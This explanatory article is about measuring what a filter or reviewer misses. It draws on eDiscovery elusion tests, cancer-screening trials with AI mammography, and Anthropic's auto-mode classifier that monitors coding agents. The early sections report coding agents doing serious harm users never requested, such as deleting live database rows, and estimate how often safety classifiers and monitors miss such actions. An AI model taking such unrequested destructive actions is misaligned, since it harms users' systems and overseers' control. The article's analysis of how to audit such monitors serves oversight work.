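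Tests with invented attacks avoid this selection problem, because whoever creates the attacks knows about all of them. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on a set of these attacks that Anthropic never saw fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it now missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic, where the agent isn't usually trying to do harm.

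A count of blocked actions is much weaker evidence. Anthropic says that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But in Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, if the classifier judged about 26 actions per session, it would block something in a tenth of sessions even if the agent never did anything dangerous. Someone has to look at the blocked actions to tell useful blocks from false alarms.

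### Serious harm among flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 under manual approval and auto mode. Its safety pipeline had flagged some sessions for review, and a model graded each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for something easily reversed such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. A score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database. The agent did harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

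Those are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged as well as on how many harmful ones it found. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind and the pipeline found 50 with serious harm in each group:

| | Sessions | Flagged | Flagged, with serious harm | Share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 794 | 50 | 6.3% |
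| Auto mode | 100,000 | 2,083 | 50 | 2.4% |

The two modes are equally dangerous in this example, and the percentages differ only because the pipeline raised more false alarms in auto mode. That could happen if, for instance, the pipeline was more likely to flag sessions with a blocked action. The real difference could also be larger than the one Anthropic reports, if the pipeline flagged a smaller share of auto-mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of either kind the pipeline examined or flagged.

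Harm that the safety pipeline didn't flag could also distort the comparison. Much of the remaining harm in auto mode comes from actions that the classifier allowed, whereas in manual sessions a person allowed them by mistake. If the pipeline misses some of the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it will miss a larger share of the harm in auto mode than in manual sessions, and auto mode will look safer than it is. For the same reason, MRI looks better in Ringham and colleagues' calculation when it misses the same cancers as the mammogram.

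Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work from those who didn't. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. "Manual approval" may also include many actions that nobody approved individually, because about half of active command-line users had set up rules that let some commands run without asking.

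The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, and it agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers, in which the truth about every command was known in advance. It can reasonably be read as modest evidence that auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people actually use it, but it doesn't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. To show that, Anthropic would need to report how many sessions of each kind the pipeline examined and flagged, and to grade a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag.

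## How can the errors that nobody saw be counted?

The most direct way to count a filter's misses is to check a random sample of what it let through. People are poor judges of how well they have searched. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, a 2022 paper, describes a study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers thought their searches had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20%.

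### No errors in 300 answers

Suppose the invented batch grows to 100,000 answers. The filter flags 5,000 and passes 95,000, of which 1,000 are wrong. Someone checks a random sample of 300 passed answers and finds no errors.

If a share *p* of the passed answers are wrong, a random sample of *n* contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The *rule of three* gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample one time in 20:

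(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

If a check of 300 items finds no errors, the error rate could therefore still be about 1%, which is 1,000 errors in 100,000 unread items. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had reported a series of operations with no deaths or complications.

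Counting rare errors requires very large samples. People would have to read about 30,000 of the sessions that OpenAI's monitor left unflagged, and find none that deserved an alert, to show that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged sessions deserved one.

The rule assumes that every unread item was equally likely to be selected and that whoever checks the sample recognises every error. A sample of last week's answers, or of the easiest ones to check, can give a badly wrong result. Even a small random sample is much better than none. Day and colleagues recommend giving the definitive test to a random share of people who screen negative, because the Begg and Greenes correction can't work without those results.

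### Reading more of the riskiest items

A random sample of 2,000 passed answers would contain about 21 errors. From that count, the company could conclude only that the filter had missed between 620 and 1,530 errors in total.

It can do better if it has some idea where the errors are. Suppose the filter gives every answer a risk score, and 5,000 of the passed answers scored just below the threshold for flagging. These borderline answers contain 800 of the missed errors, and the other 90,000 contain 200. The company samples 600 borderline answers and 1,400 of the others, then weights each error by the number of answers it represents:

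missed errors ≈ 5,000 × (errors found / 600) + 90,000 × (errors found / 1,400)

With 96 errors in the first sample and three in the second, the estimate is 800 + 193 = 993, with a range of about 790 to 1,400. A plain random sample would need roughly 4,000 answers to be as precise.

American laboratories that screen cervical smears must similarly re-examine at least 10% of the cases their technicians read as negative, including some from patients at higher than average risk.

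If the company skipped the 90,000 low-risk answers, its estimate would leave out a fifth of the missed errors, including all those in the answers that the filter rated least risky. The company checks only 1,400 answers in this group and finds three errors. Each one adds 64 to the estimate, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate noticeably.

### Documents that software discarded

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and software often discards most of a collection before anyone reads it. Lawyers have for years checked the discarded documents with an *elusion test*, which takes a sample of them to estimate what share are relevant.

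In July 2026, a federal court in California approved rules for AI review in a lawsuit against Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips. The two sides had agreed to sample the documents that AI excluded, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, and expected elusion to be no more than 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). That margin requires about 2,400 documents:

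1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) write in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that this calculation led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" among lawyers.

A filter can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. Elusion is 100% minus the negative predictive value, so it is low whenever relevant documents are rare. If 2% of a collection were relevant, software that discarded everything would meet the 3% limit. The lawyer Kelly Twigger explains in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that the Cerebras rules guard against this by also requiring the parties to report recall, or sensitivity.

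Sensitivity, or recall, is much harder to estimate than elusion. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within five percentage points takes a sample of about 385 relevant documents, which means reading 38,500 at random if 1% are relevant. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for describing samples by their margin of error in a way that implies the same precision for recall. Even when an interval is calculated for recall itself, one common method often makes it too narrow, as Webber (2012) found in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*.

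An earlier court order provides a better model for auditing a pipeline. In a price-fixing case against chicken producers, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) required random samples from three groups:

- 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant
- 500 that a person had read and rejected
- 2,000 that software had excluded from human review

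A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 in one mixed batch, without seeing where each came from or what anyone decided before. The share of relevant documents in each sample, multiplied by the size of the group, gives the number of relevant documents in that group. Then:

sensitivity ≈ found / (found + rejected by people + excluded by software)

This counts the final check's mistakes as well as the filter's. Under the order, an estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the number isn't decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new or important.

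Another order, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), sets a margin of error of three percentage points for sensitivity itself but caps the sample of rejected documents at 2,500. When relevant documents are rare, the cap will usually prevent the parties from reaching that margin.

The people affected by a filter's misses may never see the results of such a test. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which LinkedIn let an AI tool make the final decisions about relevance while people checked samples. The court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency in what they had received, which would have been hard to do without those estimates.

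### Waiting for the harm to appear

Some missed errors eventually reveal themselves. Cancer screening programmes estimate their misses from interval cancers, the ones diagnosed between screenings. Castiglione, Visioli and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District*, followed up 27,503 stool tests for bowel cancer. Screening found 65 cancers, and another 16 appeared within two years of a negative test. There are two ways to turn these numbers into a sensitivity:

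share of known cancers found: 65 / (65 + 16) ≈ 80%

share of expected cancers prevented from appearing later: 1 − 16 / 61 ≈ 74%

The 61 is the number of cancers expected in this group over the same period without screening, based on local cancer rates. Castiglione and colleagues prefer the second method because the first gives the test too much credit for finding slow-growing cancers, which may not show up within two years if the test misses them.

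Some slow cancers would never have caused symptoms. Michalopoulos and Duffy (2016), in *Estimation of overdiagnosis using short-term trends and lead time estimates*, put their share at 15% to 17% of the breast cancers found by Norway's screening programme, including non-invasive ones. Each of these counts as a success in the first formula, but would not have been counted as a miss if screening had failed to find it.

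The second formula needs a cancer rate without screening, which becomes harder to estimate the longer a programme runs. Andersen, Törnberg and colleagues (2014), in *A simple way to measure the burden of interval cancers*, therefore recommend the first kind of measure for comparing breast screening programmes. However, it can greatly overestimate sensitivity. In Copenhagen's first screening round, interval cancers made up 13% of all the cancers found but 34% of the number expected without screening. The apparent sensitivity is therefore 87% by the first method and 66% by the second.

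Follow-up can also separate the errors a filter missed from those the final check missed. In Florence, two more people developed cancer after a positive stool test, although doctors had examined them and found nothing. Including these cases lowers the estimate from 73.8% for the test to 71.5% for the whole programme. The two cancers may have developed after the examination, but they are a reason to review that stage.

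For AI outputs, the equivalents of interval cancers include customer complaints, code that developers have to undo and published corrections. A company could compare complaints about filtered answers with complaints about a random set of unfiltered ones, provided that sending those out is safe. Suppose one wrong answer in five leads to a complaint. A thousand unfiltered answers with 50 errors would produce ten complaints. If the pipeline lets 14 of the errors through, it would produce 2.8 on average:

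1 − 2.8 / 10 = 72%

This method gives the right answer even though most errors produce no complaint. It overstates the share of errors caught if the ones that get through are subtler than the ones the pipeline catches. If customers were half as likely to notice them, the pipeline would appear to catch 86%. Some errors may never produce a complaint, such as a security flaw that nobody exploits or a summary that leaves out a study its readers have never heard of.

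### Planting errors to measure reviewers

An organisation can also plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch. It then doesn't have to search for unknown errors, but the result applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to recognise.

In the United States, tests for people who read cervical smears can use real slides, which programmes may obtain from working laboratories (Code of Federal Regulations, *Cytology; gynecologic examinations*). In some cases, a reader who has failed must score at least 90% on a 20-slide retest (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The cases are realistic, but readers know they are being tested, and 20 slides is a small number. If every slide counted equally, someone who was right 80% of the time would still pass about one time in five.

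Real cases can serve as a hidden test in document review. In the *Target Method*, which Yang and colleagues describe, someone reads random documents until ten relevant ones turn up. The review then starts with no record of those ten and continues until it has found them all. A review that has found a share *r* of all relevant documents has an r¹⁰ chance of having found all ten, which is 5% when r is 74%. Finding all ten is therefore good evidence that the review has found at least about three quarters of the relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, someone has to read about 1,000 to find the initial ten.

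A company could reuse the errors from its random samples in the same way. Under passed-only review, it could put errors that the filter once missed back into the reviewers' queue, then remove them before they reached a customer. The test would still leave out errors that the people checking the random samples didn't recognise.

### Estimating misses from the overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can estimate errors from two checks of the same items. Suppose one check finds *n₁* errors, the other finds *n₂*, and *m* are the same:

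total errors ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The second check found m of the first check's n₁ errors. If it is equally good at finding all errors, its n₂ finds are that same share of the total. The number missed by both is then:

missed by both ≈ found only by the first × found only by the second / m

In the original batch of 1,000 answers, the filter finds 40 errors and a human who reads everything finds 41, with 36 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 41 / 36 ≈ 45.6, but the true total is 50. Together the two checks find 45 errors, so they miss five, although the estimate implies that they miss less than one.

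The estimate is too low because the filter and the human tend to find the same errors. This raises m, which makes it look as if few errors are left. The two sets of breast cancers discussed earlier, where later diagnoses or other examinations revealed cancers that both checks had missed, show how large the effect can be:

| | Found by both | Only by AI | Only by radiologists | Estimated missed by both | Known missed by both |
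|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues' mammograms | 575 | 66 | 141 | 16 | 82 |
| Second-breast cancers in South Korea | 205 | 66 | 38 | 12 | 145 |

When two checks tend to miss the same errors, capture-recapture gives at best a minimum. A worryingly high minimum is still useful to the company, but a low one doesn't show that few errors were missed. When the checks tend to miss different errors, the estimate is too high.

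*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related method to decide when reviewers can stop looking for relevant documents. The method worked well in simulations, including a cautious version that used a 95% confidence interval. But a confidence interval allows only for chance, so it may not cover documents that every reviewer tends to overlook.

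### Comparing two filters without knowing the total

When two filters run on the same answers and people check everything that either one flags, the number of errors that both miss doesn't affect the comparison. If there are *D* errors in total, and filter A finds *D_A* of them and filter B finds *D_B*, then:

relative sensitivity = (D_A / D) / (D_B / D) = D_A / D_B

The unknown total cancels, so the ratio can't tell a company whether either filter is good enough.

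The same ratio works if the company randomly assigns half of its answers to each filter, because both halves should contain about the same number of errors. In medical trials, this can go wrong when people know which test they will get. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests in nonblinded randomized paired screen-positive trials* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) discusses a cervical screening study that compared samples women took themselves with samples taken by a health professional. More women dropped out of the health professional group, and those who dropped out may have been at higher risk. If so, that group would have had fewer cases left to find, and its test would have looked worse than it was.

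Their solution is to give everyone who is positive on one test the other test as well, along with the definitive examination:

relative sensitivity = share of B's confirmed cases that A also finds / share of A's confirmed cases that B also finds

Suppose A finds 80% of all cases, B finds 60%, and both find 54%. A finds 54/60 = 90% of the cases B finds, while B finds 54/80 = 67.5% of the cases A finds. Dividing 90 by 67.5 gives 1.33, the same as 80/60. Each share is calculated within one group, so it doesn't matter if one group has more disease than the other. The method assumes that the order of the tests doesn't affect their results.

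Both formulas also depend on the people who confirm the cases. If those people don't recognise a kind of error that only A can find, they will count A's finds of that kind as false alarms and make A look worse.

### When the judge is wrong too

Every method so far needs someone to decide what counts as an error. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, show how much the count can depend on who decides. They reanalysed a law firm's test of two tools on 45,004 documents about opioids. An expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant, while contract lawyers had read the whole collection. Within the sample, the lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert judged relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the lawyers accepted.

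The law firm had reported a sensitivity of 88% for a generative AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning tool. But the first figure was for the AI alone, while the second also required the contract lawyers to accept each document. Cormack and Grossman compared the tools both ways:

| | Generative AI tool | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool decides alone | 88% | 97% |
| Lawyers review what the tool selects | 59.5% | 64% |

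(The older tool's 97% is less impressive than it looks, because it selected about three quarters of the collection.)

The final human check lost about a third of the documents that either tool had found and the expert judged relevant. Another expert might have agreed with the lawyers more often, and even the same expert can change their mind. In an earlier study, one archivist went through the same documents twice, and the documents selected both times made up only 60% to 81% of those selected at least once.

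When errors are rare, a judge's false alarms can distort an audit more than their misses. If a share *p* of the answers are wrong, the judge will mark this share as wrong:

p × judge's sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − judge's specificity)

If 1% of the answers are wrong, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will mark 1.9% as wrong, nearly twice the true share. Correcting this overcount takes fairly little work, because other people need to re-examine only the answers that the judge marked.

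### An audit of 100,000 answers

The company with 100,000 answers uses flagged-only review. Its reviewers reject 3,600 of the 5,000 flagged answers, all of them wrong, and approve the other 1,400, including 400 errors. An audit could combine the three samples from the chicken case with heavier sampling of borderline answers:

| Group | Answers | Sampled | Errors expected in sample | Estimated errors in group |
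|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rejected by a reviewer | 3,600 | 200 | 200 | 3,600 |
| Flagged, approved by a reviewer | 1,400 | 400 | 114 | 400 |
| Unflagged, borderline score | 5,000 | 600 | 96 | 800 |
| Unflagged, low score | 90,000 | 1,400 | 3 | 193 |

The pipeline's estimated sensitivity is 3,600 / 4,993, or 72%, with a range of about 67% to 75%. If the company sampled 2,000 unflagged answers without using the scores, the range would be wider, from 65% to 78%.

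An experienced judge should read all 2,600 answers in random order, without seeing the scores or earlier decisions. Rare errors are easier to miss, and mixing the groups raises the share of wrong answers to about one in six, from one in 95 among the unflagged answers alone.

Two other people then re-examine every answer that the judge marked as wrong, also without knowing its group. This second check matters most for the low-score answers, because each mark there represents 64 answers. A judge with 99% specificity would wrongly mark about 14 of the 1,400, which would raise the estimate for that group from about 200 errors to about 1,100.

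The judge's misses are harder to correct. If the judge misses 10% of the errors in every group, the estimated number of errors will be 10% too low, but the estimated sensitivity will still be 72% because the numerator and denominator fall by the same proportion. More likely, the judge will miss more of the errors that the filter also missed. If the judge recognises 95% of the flagged errors but only 70% of the unflagged ones, the pipeline will appear to catch 76%.

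To measure this, the company can plant 100 errors that the filter missed in earlier months and this judge hasn't seen. If the judge recognises 70 of them, the company divides its counts of unflagged errors by 0.70. With 100 planted errors, the judge's true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 78%, so the company should repeat the calculation with both figures. A first audit won't have old misses to use, but a second judge could read the 600 borderline answers independently to give a minimum for how many errors the first judge overlooked.

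The first judge would need 135 hours to check 2,700 answers at three minutes each, whereas reviewers need only 83 hours to read the 5,000 flagged answers at a minute each. The company might therefore run the full audit only when it changes the filter or the model that writes the answers, and check a few hundred unflagged answers each month in between.

The planted errors can't reveal a kind of error that nobody at the company has recognised. Customers sometimes notice such errors, so the company should compare their complaints with the audit's findings. When a complaint exposes a new kind of error, the company can plant examples of it in the next audit and look for others among the answers that the judge considered sound.

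## What happened when breast screening put AI ahead of the radiologist?

Breast screening programmes have tried AI in screening hundreds of thousands of women, and cancer registries later show many of the cancers that everyone missed. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Radiologists then discuss doubtful cases and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

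Software can be used in this process to determine how many people read a mammogram, to warn a radiologist who is about to clear one, or to take mammograms out of the queue altogether. Most of the field evidence is about the first two uses, in which a person still looks at every image.

### One reader or two

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10.

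The radiologists could see the score from the start. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but radiologists were told to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

In MASAI, radiologists therefore reviewed every mammogram and gave more attention to those with higher risk. The software couldn't clear anyone by itself, and when it failed to process 342 mammograms, those women got the standard reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), and these results complete the table below.

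| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women without cancer recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

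The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse than standard reading if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports it as "fewer missed cancer cases".

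### Why the sensitivities are hard to compare

Gommers and colleagues' sensitivities are the shares of known cancers that screening found:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The first calculation includes 420 cancers and the second only 355, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. Chance may explain some of the gap, and the rest is probably cancers in the second group that nobody had found two years after screening. If the groups had equal numbers of cancers, AI-supported reading was 29% more sensitive (338/262), whereas the published sensitivities differ by only 9%.

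The problem is most obvious for in-situ cancers, which haven't yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 with AI and 45 without. Yet sensitivity for these cancers was slightly lower with AI, at 90.7% compared with 91.8%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. In-situ cancers that screening misses, like missed precancerous lesions in cervical screening, seldom cause symptoms in time to count as interval cancers.

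Finding 76 more cancers matters less if many of them would never have caused harm. If most of the 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers. It had only 11 fewer, so many of the 76 were probably slower-growing. Fifty-three were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased most, but radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six without AI. The next round of screening would help show how many of the extra cancers mattered, because those caught early in the AI group should be missing from its count.

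MASAI also can't show which part of the procedure helped. Hernström and colleagues displayed the risk scores hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. In effect, they were trying to use the prevalence effect to improve screening. But the marks may have helped more than the scores, or the radiologists may have read better because they had less to read. The researchers are now running the software on the control group's mammograms to see how its scores change the way radiologists read.

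### Flags that the radiologists dismissed

In the MASAI trial, the AI software Transpara labelled the riskiest 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of them. They overruled the software about 400 times, which helped limit false alarms but may have led them to miss some cancers.

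Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, shows more clearly what happens when people can discard a machine's flags. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion. The initial reading was full review, but the discussion was a final check on flagged items only. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, give the results by who had raised the flag:

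| Flagged by | Mammograms | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

The consensus group was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by the AI alone, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The group was also more likely to recall a woman flagged by two radiologists than one flagged by a radiologist and the AI, although the women flagged by two radiologists were much less likely to have cancer.

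These figures don't prove that the radiologists trusted each other too much and the AI too little, though they may have. Suppose most of the flags raised only by the AI are false alarms that a radiologist can recognise at a glance, and a few are cancers that become plain once someone points them out. Radiologists who applied the same standard to every case would then recall few of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and find cancer in many of those they did recall. The AI does raise such false alarms. *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, from the Radiological Society of North America, shows a Danish mammogram that got the top risk score because of calcium in an artery, which two radiologists dismissed.

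The table doesn't show how many cancers were among the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and the group didn't recall, so we can't tell what share of correct flags the group dismissed. If two of these women had cancer, the group kept 19 of 21 correct flags, or 90%. If 18 did, which is only 1% of them, the group dismissed almost half.

Dembrower and colleagues planned the years of follow-up needed to count those cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. They also acknowledge that the AI's flags may involve signs that radiologists find less obvious. A later cancer would count as a correct flag that radiologists dismissed only if it appeared in the area the AI had flagged.

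Despite the discarded flags, AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. A final check can therefore discard some of a filter's useful flags and still leave the programme better off.

### An alert after the all-clear

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, used AI software whose flags were harder to ignore. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the software, made by the Berlin company Vara, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It tagged more than half of the mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed an alert only if the radiologist judged the image unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

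Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so this was also full review. The alert, which Vara calls a safety net, also follows the advice to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's result. Unlike most such designs, it interrupts them only when their judgment differs from that result.

Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times. These second looks led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

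About a quarter of the women for whom an alert appeared in the German study were eventually recalled, compared with 4.6% of those whom only the AI flagged in ScreenTrustCAD. One likely reason is that the German alerts were rarer. The AI in ScreenTrustCAD flagged 5.5% of all mammograms, so radiologists had more false alarms to review. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that the German radiologists rejected.

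The "normal" tag is more worrying, since it might encourage radiologists to skim. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. Vara's software also classified the control group's mammograms, without showing the result to radiologists, which allows a rough comparison:

| Mammograms that the AI classified as normal | Radiologist could see the tag | Radiologist couldn't |
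|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

Radiologists who could see the tag found 20 cancers. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. The difference could be a sign of automation bias, but it could also be chance, and radiologists recalled these women at least as often when they saw the tag. Even if the tag led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts helped them find many more than that.

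### How radiologists sorted themselves

Overall, PRAIM found an adjusted rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the AI software. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This moved healthy women into the AI group and women with cancer into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

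Their adjustment gives the most weight to comparisons in which the same radiologists read the same kind of case (tagged or untagged) about equally often with and without AI. It seems reasonable, and when the researchers checked it with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, they found almost none. But the result depends heavily on the adjustment. In the raw data, radiologists recalled more women with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4), while after adjustment they recalled slightly fewer with AI. If radiologists chose the AI viewer for a reason the researchers didn't record, the adjustment can't remove its effect. MASAI avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI.

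The increase was also mostly in in-situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it can't show whether women were better protected.

### Five extra months between screenings

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI for all its breast screening in November 2021. As in MASAI, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated likely to be normal, and two read the rest. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 58,246 women screened after the change with 60,751 screened before it.

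| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Median time since last screening | 845 days | 993 days |

The reading workload fell by a third. The results look even better than MASAI's, because radiologists found more cancers while recalling fewer women.

The last row shows that women screened with AI had gone about five months longer since their previous mammogram, so their cancers had had more time to develop and grow. That interval was 17.5% longer, and the detection rate rose by 18%. Cancers don't accumulate in exact proportion to time, and some of these women would have been attending for the first time, but the delay alone could explain much of the increase. It can't easily explain the fall in false alarms from 2.39% to 1.63%, so that fall is better evidence that the new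 procedure helped. But other things may have changed over those two years, and a before-and-after study can't separate their effects from the AI's.

Women in the study had at least 180 days of follow-up, which is too short to assess missed cancers, according to the RSNA article. These figures therefore can't show whether a single reader missed more of the cancers in low-risk mammograms.

### 19,917 mammograms marked normal by software alone

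In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a machine called AutoPap to sort cervical smears before anyone looked at them. Laboratories could file the slides it ranked as least suspicious, up to a quarter of the total, without human review. This was an early form of flagged-only review. As in diabetic eye screening, abnormalities that were missed could often be caught at the next routine test.

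AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the same idea on mammograms from 31,301 women, with results published in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI strategy used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. It automatically classified mammograms scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with the software's help.

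Every mammogram also went through the standard process, in which two radiologists read it without AI, so no woman depended on the software alone and the researchers could see which cancers the software would have filtered out. Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers.

| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
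| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The software removed 19,917 mammograms, including 11 with cancers that standard reading found. It passed the other 241 of the 252 known cancers (95.6%) to the radiologists. They found 228 and missed 13, slightly more than the 11 the software had removed.

In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with its software to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, because the count should include cancers that the software flagged but a radiologist then missed. The flag leaves those women no better off.

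The result still favours the AI strategy, and it bears out Fan and colleagues' objection to simulations that keep the radiologists' old verdicts. In Córdoba, radiologists who read about a third of the mammograms, with the software's help, found 30 more cancers than those who read them all. They also recalled about 220 more women. Recalls rose by nearly 15% in relative terms, above the trial's 5% limit, so the trial failed on that measure. But about one in seven of the extra recalls led to an extra cancer, about the same yield as ordinary recalls, so the radiologists weren't flagging more images indiscriminately.

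Nearly all the gain came from women who had ordinary flat mammograms. Among the 13,968 who had tomosynthesis, which produces layered images, the two strategies performed about equally well. Nine of the 11 cancers that the software filtered out were in this group. The layered images may give radiologists information that the software uses less well. If so, leaving scans unread by a radiologist is riskier at hospitals with better images.

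### Cancers that neither strategy found

AITIC's 252 cancers don't include any that both strategies missed. Some of the missed cancers will have appeared later as interval cancers, which a filter is most likely to have scored low.

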